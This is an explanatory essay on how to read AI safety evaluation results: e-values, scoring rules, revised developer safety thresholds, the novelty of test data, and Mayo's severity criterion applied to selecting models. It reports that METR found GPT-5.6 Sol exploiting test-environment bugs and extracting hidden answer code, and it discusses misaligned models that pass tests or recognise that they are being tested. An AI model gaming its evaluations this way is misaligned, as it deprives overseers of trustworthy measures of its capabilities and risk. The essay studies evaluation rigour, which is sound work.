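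Grünwald (2022), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, calculates the consequences when a better result leads to a bolder decision. His example is about vaccination policy, but the arithmetic applies to model releases too. Suppose that wrongly giving a model to selected testers costs 20 units, a general release 100 and publishing its weights 500. The developer wants the expected cost for an unsafe model to be at most 1 unit. An intuitive rule is to take the boldest step for which the p-value times the cost is at most 1, which means p-values of at most 5%, 1% and 0.2% respectively. For a model exactly at the limit, the expected cost is

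(5% − 1%) × 20 + (1% − 0.2%) × 100 + 0.2% × 500 = 2.6

This is 2.6 times the limit, and with more possible steps it can grow without bound. The same happens when the options themselves depend on the data, for instance if management proposes publishing the weights only after an excellent result. (Grünwald's printed example of that case gives three times the limit, but the rule he states gives two.)

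His solution is to replace p-values with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number that the evaluator calculates from the data by a method fixed in advance. Its average must be at most 1 if the model is unsafe, so a large e-value is evidence of safety. The developer may take a step only if its loss is at most the e-value times the tolerable expected loss. If the model is unsafe, the expected loss is then no more than the tolerable amount, because the e-value averages at most 1. This holds however the developer chooses the step, so the level can depend on the data.

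A natural e-value for a safety evaluation is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the results are under two failure rates. To test whether a model's failure rate is 2% or higher, the evaluator might divide the probability of the results at a 0.5% rate by their probability at a 2% rate. Each harmful reply then multiplies the e-value by 0.25, and each safe one by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015. The table shows some results for 500 fresh prompts.

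| Failures in 500 | p-value | e-value | Significance level the e-value supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3% | 121 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 30 | 3.4% |
| 4 | 2.8% | 7.3 | 14% |

The last column is 1 divided by the e-value. With three failures, the developer can pass the model at any level of 3.4% or higher, even if someone chooses the level after seeing the result. However, this test has less power than an ordinary test with a preset level of 5%, which a model with four failures would pass. With this e-value, four failures are too many to pass at 5%.

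To use an e-value, the evaluator must choose the comparison rate of 0.5% before seeing the data. Grünwald cautions that systematic work on e-values began only in 2019, and that many standard problems still have p-values but no good e-values. E-values also don't correct for a changed metric or a selective exclusion rule, which alter the data that go into the calculation.

### One model, three scoring rules

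A dispute over scoring can matter far more than any of these statistical adjustments. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, faced one in June 2026 when it wanted to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a longer horizon is more capable and, for some risks, more dangerous.

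GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on many of the tasks. METR (2026) counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The detected rate was higher than for any other public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

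| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The confidence interval for the standard scoring rule excludes both of the other estimates, because it accounts for chance under that rule but not for the choice of rule. Without a standard rule, an evaluator that published only one of the three estimates could have placed the model roughly level with older systems or far ahead of them.

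Counting cheating as failure measures whether the model can do the task as set. But a model that finds and exploits a flaw in its test environment has also shown some ability, so a score of zero may understate what it could do outside the test. Leaving the attempts out avoids having to score them, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

METR published all three figures, said which rule was standard and called none of them a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model does not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

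### Changes to developers' safety frameworks

The Critical threshold comes from a safety framework, a document in which a developer defines levels of dangerous capability and the precautions each level requires. These thresholds are like pass marks, except that a model is usually supposed to stay below them. Developers expect to revise them, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers whose policies provide for updates.

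In April 2025, OpenAI published a heavily revised second version of its Preparedness Framework. It reduced its capability levels to two, High and Critical, which it described as clear thresholds that correspond to specific operational commitments. It also moved persuasion from the framework to its other policies. According to Fortune (2025), the company had previously said it would not release a model above "medium risk". Under the new version, it would consider releasing a high-risk model with appropriate safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar.

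OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again in August 2026, while it was assessing a model called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Later that month, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. OpenAI described the change as part of a general tightening of its standards. Although the rewrite was in progress, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so.

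Anthropic's thresholds have changed more often, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of the changes. One change was to the threshold for AI systems that could help create novel chemical or biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, gives the earlier definition as a model that could "significantly help threat actors", such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes like COVID-19. On 26 May 2026 Anthropic changed this to a model that could "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier. Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat of concern more closely.

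The new definition is harder to meet in that replacing a world-leading specialist is more than giving significant help, but easier in that it covers weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 as well as worse ones. Two weeks later, in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It added that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That finding is close to the old definition's requirement of significant help, but the old definition also required more destructive weapons. It is unclear from the public documents whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold.

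Revisions can also add precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of its Critical Capability Levels in September 2025 to identify the threats that need the strictest handling. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger an assessment and mitigation before a model reaches the critical level. The same update raised the security standard for misuse risks.

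There is good reason to change a poorly defined threshold even when a model is close to it. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy included a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in April that this could mean doubling either the overall rate of progress or only researchers' productivity. The two can differ greatly, because doubling productivity need not double progress, so two honest assessors could have reached opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The company chose the first meaning. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were speeding up research but overall progress was constant or slowing for other reasons.

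A threshold can also be clear but wrong. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a certain level of autonomous capability as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it no longer believed that level required them. The same revision replaced prespecified evaluations with a broader argument that a model is far enough from the threshold. Anthropic argued that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests change often. These are real drawbacks of fixing everything in advance, but the broader argument leaves more for the developer to decide after seeing the results, even if the wording of the threshold never changes.

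*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that being honest about constraints is better than retaining promises that a company will not follow in practice. That is a reason to revise commitments openly. Anthropic's dated log lets outsiders see when each change took effect, but not how a particular model would have fared under the previous wording. A developer that revises a threshold while assessing a model could show this by publishing its judgement under both versions, much as METR did with its three scoring rules.

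## Novelty: which data count as a fresh test

Most of the remedies so far involve testing on fresh data, but it isn't obvious what makes data fresh. After engineers patched candidate D to refuse harmful requests in fictional stories, a new set of story prompts would be new to D, but the engineers had designed the patch for exactly that kind of prompt. Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about the closely related question of whether data support a hypothesis less if someone built the hypothesis to fit them.

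### Prediction and accommodation

In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) says that a hypothesis accommodates data if somebody designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. Predictivism is the view that data support a hypothesis more if it predicted them than if it accommodated them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell, who argued that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance and so must be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later suggested that prediction seems better because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that reason provides the extra support.

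Patrick Maher used coin tosses to argue for the value of prediction. One person watches 99 tosses, reports the results and predicts that the 100th will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Both predict heads on the 100th toss, and both predictions fit the same 99 results, but most people would trust the second person more. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly by luck is about 1 in 6 × 10^29, so she very probably has a reliable method.

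Marc Lange changed one detail of the example, making the 99 results strictly alternate between tails and heads. The second person's advantage then almost disappears, because anyone can see the pattern. Lange concluded that what matters is whether the parts of a hypothesis are connected, so that success on some of them is a reason to expect success on the rest. A patched model raises the same issue. Its success on nine prompts is evidence about a tenth if it has learned a rule that covers all nine, but not if it has learned nine separate refusals.

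Accommodated data, meaning data that a hypothesis was built to fit, can still support that hypothesis. Some philosophers have denied this, because such a hypothesis was never at risk from the data. Colin Howson's counterexample is an urn of black and white tickets. Somebody draws a large number of tickets, putting each one back, and proposes that the share of black tickets in the urn is close to the share drawn. This hypothesis is taken directly from the draws, and they support it very well. Test results support an ordinary reported score in the same way, as long as nobody has tuned the model on the prompts.

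### From unknown to unused

Karl Popper held that a theory deserves credit only for risky predictions, which anyone who did not know the theory would have thought likely to fail. Imre Lakatos similarly judged a research programme by whether its successive theories predicted new facts. Both counted a fact as novel only if nobody knew it to be true when the theorist built the theory.

This makes the strength of evidence depend on when the data happened to be discovered. Long before Copernicus, astronomers knew that planets sometimes seem to stop and move backwards. In his theory this follows directly from the Earth's motion, because the Earth and the other planets overtake one another as they circle the Sun. In Ptolemy's theory the Earth stands still, and astronomers had to add smaller circles to the planets' paths and adjust them to match the observations. The backward motion supports Copernicus's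 theory much more strongly, even though it was known before either theory was proposed.

Elie Zahar proposed in 1973 that a fact is novel if it was not part of the problem that the theorist set out to solve. He also described a slightly different idea, which later writers call use-novelty. Data are use-novel for a theory if nobody used them to construct it, even if they were already known. By this standard, an old benchmark can be a fresh test of a new model, provided that neither its items nor its results influenced the model. Alan Musgrave instead counted a fact as novel if the best competing theory does not predict it. When engineers have patched a model, the main rival to "it has learned to refuse such requests" is "it has learned these prompts". Both predict a good result on a rerun, so that result would not be novel by Musgrave's definition.

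Jarrett Leplin and others object that a theorist's knowledge and intentions have no bearing on whether the theory is true. Likewise, a finished model has the same true failure rate however its developer arrived at it. But nobody can read that rate off the model's parameters, so an evaluator has to infer it from a score, and it helps to know whether the developer shaped the model to get that score. On this view, which philosophers call weak predictivism, prediction matters as a sign of something else, such as a reliable method, rather than for its own sake.

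John Worrall adds that using data to build a theory disqualifies them as a fresh test only if the theorist needed them. Suppose a developer gives every model the same refusal training, using a recipe it settled long ago, and runs the 500 prompts before and after. The developer had the first results, but the finished model would have been identical without them, so the second score is still a fresh measurement.

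Outsiders can rarely check a claim like that. Douglas and Magnus (2013) point out in *State of the field* that it is fairly easy to establish when a scientist learned something but harder to establish whether she used it. They suggest treating doubtful cases as accommodation, which still provides some support. Michael Gardner worried that a theorist may tailor a theory to a known result without realising it, so he preferred to ask only what the theorist knew. By his standard, safety evaluation results would stop being fresh for any model built by engineers who have seen them. This is strict, but a developer could use access logs to document who has seen the results.

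### What tuned data can support

Worrall also distinguishes evidence for a particular version of a theory from evidence for the theory in general. One of his examples is the wave theory of light, which does not specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can calculate that wavelength by passing the light through two slits and measuring the pattern of bright and dark bands. The version of the theory that includes this wavelength is bound to fit those bands, because physicists used them to calculate it.

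For someone who already accepts that light is a wave, the bands are strong evidence of the wavelength, but according to Worrall they are not evidence that light is a wave. If the wave theory with that wavelength then correctly predicts the pattern from a single slit, this result supports both that version of the theory and the wave theory in general.

Evaluation results used in tuning are like the two-slit bands. The general theory might be that training on good responses makes models safe. That theory doesn't specify which responses to use or how long to train, so the developer chooses both by looking at evaluation scores. If we already accept that such training carries over to similar prompts, a good final score is evidence that this model now behaves well on them. It isn't evidence that the training method makes models safe, because the developer would have kept adjusting the method until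 some version scored well.

Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, discuss a refinement by Gerhard Schurz, on which fitting a theory to data gives it no support if it could have been fitted equally well to any other data. If the theory might not have fitted, a successful fit does support it.

The amount of freedom in the tuning therefore matters. With enough fine-tuning, almost any model will refuse nine known prompts, so success on those nine is not evidence that the method works. But suppose a developer tries eight one-sentence additions to the system prompt, and the best one reduces the failure rate on 500 prompts from 22% to 3%. Choosing among eight sentences leaves very little room to fit individual prompts, and the drop is about ten standard errors, so the result is strong evidence that the sentence helps with such prompts, even though the developer chose it by its score.

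### Overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is faulty only when it fails to guard against overfitting (fitting the chance errors in the data as well as the real pattern). In one of their examples, Marsha measures her desk, reads 150 centimetres and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. There is nothing wrong with her hypothesis, even though she built it from the data.

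More flexible hypotheses need some protection. Hitchcock and Sober rely on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model will predict new data without requiring any:

score = ln(probability of the data under the best-fitting version) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, and a higher score is better. Adding parameters never makes the best fit to the old data worse, and subtracting k corrects for this advantage.

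Before its patch, Candidate D failed six of 60 story prompts and three of the other 440. The table compares three hypotheses about those failures.

| Hypothesis | k | Fit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure rate for all prompts | 1 | −45.1 | −46.1 |
| One rate for stories and one for the rest | 2 | −37.5 | −39.5 |
| A separate rate for each prompt | 500 | 0 | −500 |

The last hypothesis fits perfectly because it gives the nine failed prompts a rate of 100% and the others a rate of 0%, but it is useless for predicting what D will do with a new prompt. (Akaike's formula is reliable only when there are many more data points than parameters, so the −500 is an illustration.) The hypothesis with two rates has the best score, but its penalty covers only the extra rate and not the search that led engineers to single out stories. If they considered 50 possible patterns while reading the failures,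 the table overstates the support for this hypothesis.

Hitchcock and Sober also imagine two scientists, Penny and Annie, with the same data. Penny builds her theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on all of it. If they propose the same theory, or if others can calculate and compare their Akaike scores, it makes no difference that Penny predicted and Annie accommodated. If nobody knows what the theories are or how the scientists built them, Penny's success is a reason to think she did not overfit.

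Safety evaluators usually know too little to estimate overfitting without new data. A language model has billions of parameters, but evaluators can't tell much from that number about how closely a short round of fine-tuning has fitted the model to 500 prompts. There is also no standard statistical correction for the overfitting that can result when engineers read nine failures and write training data in response. New prompts are therefore the most practical check for overfitting.

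Douglas and Magnus point out that the argument about overfitting covers only the step from raw data to a pattern, such as from 500 replies to a failure rate. It does not cover theories that explain the pattern. An accurate failure rate would not show whether the model refuses because it recognises harm or because it recognises certain phrases.

### Using data twice

Worrall concludes that data used to set a theory's free parameters cannot also confirm the theory. Steele and Werndl call this the no-double-counting rule and find that none of the main statistical accounts of evidence fully supports it.

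On the Bayesian account, new data change the probability of every version of every theory under consideration. Setting a parameter means updating the probabilities of one theory's versions, and the same data can also make that theory more or less probable than its rivals. Worrall's rule holds in some special cases. Suppose two equally probable theories each have three unknown parameters and make exact predictions. Three data points may fix the parameters in both theories without favouring either, and a fourth can then decide between them. Language models give variable replies, so evaluation data rarely divide cleanly into points that set parameters and points that test theories.

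Ordinary significance testing also allows double-counting. Steele and Werndl describe a climate study in which Willett and colleagues used records from 1973 to 2003 to estimate how strongly humidity had responded to human and natural influences. The 95% confidence interval for the human influence did not include zero. The same records therefore provided both an estimate of the human influence and evidence against a model without it.

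Some methods for choosing between models give novel data a special role. The simplest form of cross-validation leaves out one data point at a time, fits the model to the rest, and measures its error on the missing point. In an example with six points, Steele and Werndl compare a model with two variables to one with only the first. The larger model fits all six points slightly better, but its average error on the missing points is 19.0, compared with 13.8 for the smaller one. Each of these errors is measured on a novel point, but all six points are then used to set the chosen model's final parameters. Akaike's method uses no novel data and instead subtracts a penalty for using the same data twice.

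These methods support Worrall's view that novelty matters, but not his ban on using data twice. A developer can use safety results twice if it corrects for the second use, for example by applying the Bonferroni method when it picks the best of 20 candidates. Deborah Mayo judges a test by its severity, meaning whether a false claim would probably have failed it. Steele and Werndl agree with her that some good classical procedures involve double-counting.

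Debate continues over whether a theory is better confirmed by data that played no part in its construction than by data it was designed to fit. Pekka Syrjänen returned to the question in *Synthese* in 2023, as Rubin reports in *Critical Metascience*. Dellsén argues that accommodation, or fitting a theory to existing data, has an advantage. Scientists may be tempted to manipulate or invent data to confirm a prediction they have made, but nobody can have faked earlier data to support a hypothesis that did not yet exist. He allows that prediction may have other advantages.

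A developer that announces its model is safe and then runs a fresh evaluation itself is similarly tempted, and its staff may resolve doubtful gradings in the model's favour even without any fraud. Fresh prompts do not prevent this, so it also matters who runs and grades the test.

### Five grades of freshness

Novelty can be a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Mario Alai's version of the concept, in which data are more novel the more they differ in kind from the data used to build the theory and the less probable they were beforehand. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has similarly warned that when climate models are tuned, quantities closely related to the tuned ones provide "only weak tests".

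Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science*, quote this advice as part of a consensus they find too sweeping. But they accept that scientists are right to be sceptical of ad hoc adjustments made to improve a model's fit. Patching a model to fix particular failures is often this kind of adjustment.

The table lists five ways to make a safety evaluation fresher, with the claim that each one tests.

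| What is new | Claim it tests | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Samples: new replies to the old prompts | The model is consistently safe on these prompts | It may have learned only these prompts |
| Prompts from the same generator | The true failure rate is low | The model may have learned only the types of prompt that the generator produces |
| Scenario families | Good behaviour carries over to types of situation that did not guide training | The developer may have overlooked the same dangers in training and testing |
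| Evaluators who have not seen earlier results | The result does not depend on the developer's choice of scenarios and graders | The evaluators may happen to write familiar tests, or the model may recognise that it is in a test |
| Later deployment data | The deployment failure rate is low | Some failures may go unnoticed, and usage may change |

Even an unseen prompt is not a fully fresh test if prompts of its type guided the training. If D now refuses the six story prompts it had failed, it might have learned to refuse only those prompts, harmful requests in stories, or disguised harmful requests in general. Suppose D complies with 1% of disguised requests where the training worked and 10% where it did not. The next table gives the chance that D completes a test without failures in each case.

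| Test | Learned only the old prompts | Learned about stories | Learned about disguises in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six old story prompts | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 50 new story prompts | 0.5% | 61% | 61% |
| 50 prompts with a disguise that training did not cover | 0.5% | 0.5% | 61% |

Good results on new stories, even 5,000 of them, cannot show whether D works on other disguises. Only the last test could show that. Anthropic found a real gap between results on similar and different scenarios when it trained a model on near-copies of its blackmail scenarios.

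Deciding what counts as a new scenario family takes judgement. Blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime all involve a tempting opportunity for the model to do harm. Engineers who trained against that temptation would have been addressing all three, even though they look like separate families. One practical check is whether the engineers' description of the problem they were trying to fix also describes the new scenario. If it does, the scenario is probably not new enough.

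Using independent evaluators does not guarantee a fresh test either. Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, adjusts her theory to fit it and then publicly predicts the same result. A developer could do something similar by privately running an outside group's published evaluation and fixing the failures before the group tests the model. The evaluators would not know about the earlier results, but those results would still have shaped the model. The evaluators need tests that the developer has not seen.

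The order of the five grades is therefore only rough. An outside group that writes another 500 story prompts may learn less about D than the developer's engineers would from 50 prompts of a different kind.

Deployment data are the most direct evidence about real use, but they arrive after the release decision. They are also a fresh test only of the model that produced them. Once engineers train the next model to avoid the failures users found, the data are tuning data for that model.

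None of these tests can establish that a training method makes models safe, because each is run on one finished model. To test the method, a developer would have to fix its details in advance, apply it to models that were not used to design it, and measure the results on scenarios that were not used either. If the first of those models does badly and the engineers change the method until that model does well, they will need another model to test the revised method.

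## Severity: whether an unsafe model would have failed

An unsafe model can pass a fresh test if the test is easy enough. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, therefore judges a result by how hard it would have been to get if the claim it supports were false. Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, says that a claim passes a severe test if it meets two conditions:

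1. The result fits the claim.
2. The test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false.

Eight failures in 500 prompts fit the claim that a model's true failure rate is below 3%. The test's severity depends on how often a model with a true rate of 3% or more would have had more than eight failures.

Mayo and John Worrall, the philosopher who defends use-novelty, agree that reused data are suspect because a good fit may have been too easy to get. But in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts* (2014), Mayo argues that novelty is neither necessary nor sufficient for a severe test. One of her examples is a dent in her own car. She searched near the scene for a car whose tail fin matched the dent, and when she found one, the police had its driver back into her car. The fin fit the dent perfectly and had silver paint chips on it. Although she had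 used the dent to find the suspect, it was still evidence against him, because a car that hadn't hit hers would have been very unlikely to match so well.

### Sure to fit, or likely to be wrong

Mayo thinks people distrust all double use of data because they confuse the chance that a procedure will end in some claim that fits the data with the chance that it will end in a false claim, and only the second matters for severity.

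A claim can pass a severe test even when it is built from the same data used to test it. When Marsha measures her desk with a tape measure, the length she reports is certain to fit her reading, but she is rarely wrong by more than a centimetre. Similarly, a 95% confidence interval is calculated from the data, and the method gives an interval that misses the true value only 5% of the time.

Repeating a test until the result is significant is a bad case of double use. Suppose a researcher tests whether an average differs from zero, looks at the data after every ten observations, and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. If the true average is zero, the chance of a false finding is 5% at the first look, about 19% by the tenth and 25% by the twentieth, and a researcher who keeps going indefinitely will eventually get one. A developer could similarly keep testing a model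 with a true failure rate of 3% on fresh sets of 500 prompts until it failed on eight or fewer prompts in a set. Each set has a 3.5% chance of giving that result, so this would take 28 runs on average.

Mayo uses the term "construction rule" for the method of getting from data to a claim, and she assesses severity for the rule as well as the claim. How well a claim has been tested can therefore differ between two people who reach it by different rules.

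Explaining away an awkward result can also be either good or bad, as two of Mayo's examples show. Immanuel Velikovsky claimed that cataclysms had struck ancient peoples. When a culture that kept records had not recorded any, he concluded that it had collective amnesia. This rule would have saved his theory from any gap in the records, whether or not there had been amnesia. In 1919, astronomers rejected a set of eclipse photographs that seemed to contradict Einstein. They did so because the sun's heat had distorted the mirror, which they could show with established methods of analysis.

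A developer who dismisses some test failures as ambiguous prompts or grading mistakes may be correcting real errors or explaining away unsafe behavior. The corrections are much more credible if reviewers regrade a mixture of failures and successes without knowing which is which.

Searching through data need not weaken a test, and can even strengthen it. Mayo's *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025) gives the example of searching a DNA database for a match with a crime-scene sample, where there was certainly a criminal and false matches are rare. A search for harmful behaviour is often similar. If a tester tries 10,000 prompts and one of them gets working malware from a model, the long search is no reason to doubt that the model can write malware. But a longer search gives the grader more chances to make a mistake, so someone should check that the malware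 works. A search for a good safety score is different, because a long enough search will find one even for an unsafe model.

### The severity of eight failures in 500

If a model's true failure rate is 3%, the chance of eight or fewer failures in 500 independent prompts is 3.5%. For a single model named in advance, the severity of the claim "the true rate is below 3%" is therefore

1 − 0.035 = 0.96

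The calculation should use a rate of 3%, because a model with a higher rate would be even more likely to do worse.

Now suppose the model was the best of 20 independent candidates. If all 20 have a true rate of 3%, the chance that every one of them has more than eight failures is

(1 − 0.035)^20 = 0.49

Eight failures is close to the number expected for the best of 20 such candidates. The test would have given a worse result only about half the time, so eight failures is weak evidence that the winner's rate is below 3%. Assuming that all 20 candidates have a 3% rate is the least favourable case, because if the others were safer, one of them would often have scored better than a candidate at 3%.

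Mayo makes the same calculation for a study that compares breast-fed and bottle-fed children on 20 health outcomes and reports only the one with the smallest p-value, about 5%. If feeding made no difference to any of the outcomes, the chance of at least one p-value that small would be about 64%. The claim that the reported difference is real therefore has a severity of only about 0.36. The severity would have been 0.95 if the researchers had chosen that outcome in advance.

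The table extends the safety example to other claims and to correlated candidates, using a normal approximation for the correlation.

| Claim after 8 failures in 500 | One model named in advance | Best of 20, correlation 0.8 | Best of 20, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate below 2% | 0.67 | 0.33 | below 0.001 |
| True rate below 3% | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| True rate below 4% | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

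Correlation helps because candidates that succeed and fail on the same prompts give the developer fewer separate chances to be lucky. With a correlation of 1, picking the best of 20 would be no different from testing one model. The last row shows that the winner's score is still useful, because the test is as severe for the claim that the best-scoring of 20 independent candidates is below 4% as for the claim that one named model is below 3%.

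A severity of 0.96 means that a model just at the limit would have done worse on the test 96% of the time. Severity is not the probability that a claim is true, because it does not account for how common such models are.

Running the winner on 500 fresh prompts removes the effect of selection. If it again has eight failures, the severity for the claim that its failure rate is below 3% is 0.96, however many candidates the developer started with. But a winner with a true rate of 3% will average 15 failures on the fresh prompts, and a result of 15 has a severity of only 0.43. Severity also falls if the developer would have responded to a failed confirmation run by giving the runner-up its own fresh run, and then the third-placed candidate. An unsafe model would then have had three chances to pass, and the severity of a result of eight failures would be 0.90.

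### Hitchcock and Sober's objection

Hitchcock and Sober object that the severity criterion cannot separate good double use from bad. They think its second condition can be read in two ways, and that each gives a wrong answer.

On one interpretation of severity, the test result must be unlikely to fit whatever claim the researcher would have made. Marsha would have reported a length that fitted her measurement however long the desk was, so her measurement would have no severity. On the other interpretation, the result must be unlikely to fit the particular claim she did make, if that claim is false. This gives the right answer for Marsha, but it ignores how the researcher arrived at the claim. The best of 20 candidates would get a severity of 0.96, the same as if the developer had named it in advance.

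Mayo replies that this is a false dilemma, because severity depends on how often the whole procedure, including how it chooses a claim, would arrive at a false one. Measuring with a tape measure seldom does, so Marsha's claim is well tested, but picking the best of 20 often does, so the winner's severity is 0.49. Marsha would have reported about 200 centimetres if the desk had been that wide. Mayo imagines a critic complaining about this, but it is what a good measurement should do.

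The reply works for both examples, but someone has to specify what the procedure was. Suppose the 20 candidates came from one training run, and the developer had already abandoned 60 from three earlier runs. If any of the 80 could have been selected on its score, the severity is 0.06 rather than 0.49. If the developer abandoned the first 60 because they ran too slowly, they do not count. The safety results alone cannot show which calculation is right.

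For some procedures, nobody can calculate severity. Mayo says she was surprised by how often statistics has no general method for calculating it. When engineers read a model's failures and write new training data, nobody can list everything they would have done if the results had been different. It may still be possible to ask whether one specific error would have shown up. For example, if candidate D's patch was narrow, 50 new story prompts would almost certainly have revealed it. Those prompts are a severe test of whether the patch works on stories, even without a severity figure for the whole development process.

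### Whether discarded results matter

Many Bayesians reject the idea that evidence depends on results that did not occur. According to the likelihood principle, data bear on a hypothesis only through how probable the observed data are under that hypothesis. Eight failures in 500 prompts are about 7.5 times as probable if a model's true failure rate is 1.6% as if it is 3%. This ratio is the same whether the developer planned to use 500 prompts or stopped at 500 because the score looked good, and whether or not the developer tested and discarded 19 other models.

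Edwards, Lindman and Savage defended this view in 1963. Mayo reports that they accepted that an experimenter who keeps testing will eventually reject any exact hypothesis, even a true one, but held that the data mean the same as if the sample size had been fixed in advance. Savage also complained that taking the stopping plan into account makes evidence depend on the experimenter's private intentions. Mayo answers that a plan to stop or select changes how often the test misleads, which is as objective a property of the test as its sample size.

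Likelihood ratios offer some protection against repeated testing. Suppose a tester compares two rates fixed in advance, such as 1.6% and 3%, and keeps adding prompts. If the true rate is 3%, the chance that the ratio reaches 20 to 1 in favour of 1.6% is at most 5%, however long the testing continues. But this limit applies to each model separately. With 20 independent models, each with a true rate of 3%, the chance that at least one reaches 20 to 1 could be as high as 64%.

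The likelihood principle also does not justify leaving the discarded models out of a system card. The developer has seen all the scores, but a reader sees only that the chosen model had eight failures. Because that result was selected, even a Bayesian reader must consider how probable it was that the best of an unknown number of models would do this well.

### Discarding models until one passes

We can compare the two views using MacDermott's example, in which 10% of models are aligned and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The developer trains models independently, discards any that fail and releases the first that passes. The table shows what happens if the developer stops after a fixed number of attempts.

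| Most attempts allowed | Chance that a model that passes is aligned | Chance of releasing a misaligned model | Chance of releasing a misaligned model if none is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 10% |
| 5 | 50% | 31% | 41% |
| 10 | 50% | 43% | 65% |
| No limit | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A passing model has the same 50% chance of being aligned whether it was the first or the tenth one tested, because each model is a separate draw and earlier failures do not change the one that passed. But allowing more attempts makes the developer more likely to eventually release a misaligned model, and also more likely to release an aligned one.

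Someone deciding whether to trust the model that passed needs the 50% figure. Severity would be a poor guide here, because the claim that the model is aligned gets a severity of 0.90 if the developer allowed one attempt and 0.35 if the developer allowed ten, although the model is equally likely to be aligned in both cases. A regulator deciding whether developers may keep trying until a model passes needs the figures for releases. If no current training method works, allowing unlimited attempts is certain to end in the release of a misaligned model.

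The 50% figure also depends on the models being independent. If they are all variations on one idea, each failure makes it less likely that the idea works, so a Bayesian would also want to know how many models the developer discarded.

### Are leaderboards severe tests?

In March 2025, Mayo gave a talk at a conference on AI and society at Emory University. The philosopher Ben Jantzen asked whether severity could guide the use of benchmarks in machine learning. He argued that leaderboards allow something like repeating a test until the result is significant, because participants can raise their scores without improving their models' performance on unseen data. He said that a central practice of the field fails to test its claims severely by Mayo's standard.

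Mayo reports replying that competitions have safeguards, such as hidden test data and limits on submissions. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) go further in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, arguing that competitions have had to develop effective measures against leakage because some participants try to cheat, and that the rest of the field should use them more. Jantzen agreed that many researchers insist on rigorous tests, but thought that some communities do not share this concern.

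The computer scientist Ben Recht, who co-wrote the 2019 studies of ImageNet and Kaggle, seemed to be one of those who weren't worried. Mayo understood him to question whether restrictions or even hidden data are needed, though she says she is still unsure of his position. He had written in a blog post that people can in theory climb a leaderboard without improving, but that he does not see this happening in practice and does not know why it doesn't. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* proposes one explanation, which is that models developed for ImageNet agree with one another much more than their accuracy alone would imply.

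Mayo suggested that either the theory does not describe real competitions or participants do not try to exploit them. She also noticed that tests in a paper Recht co-wrote often found statistically significant differences between public and private scores, though she acknowledged that the differences might be small. Small differences would fit what Roelofs and colleagues found on Kaggle. With thousands of test cases, even a difference too small to matter can be statistically significant.

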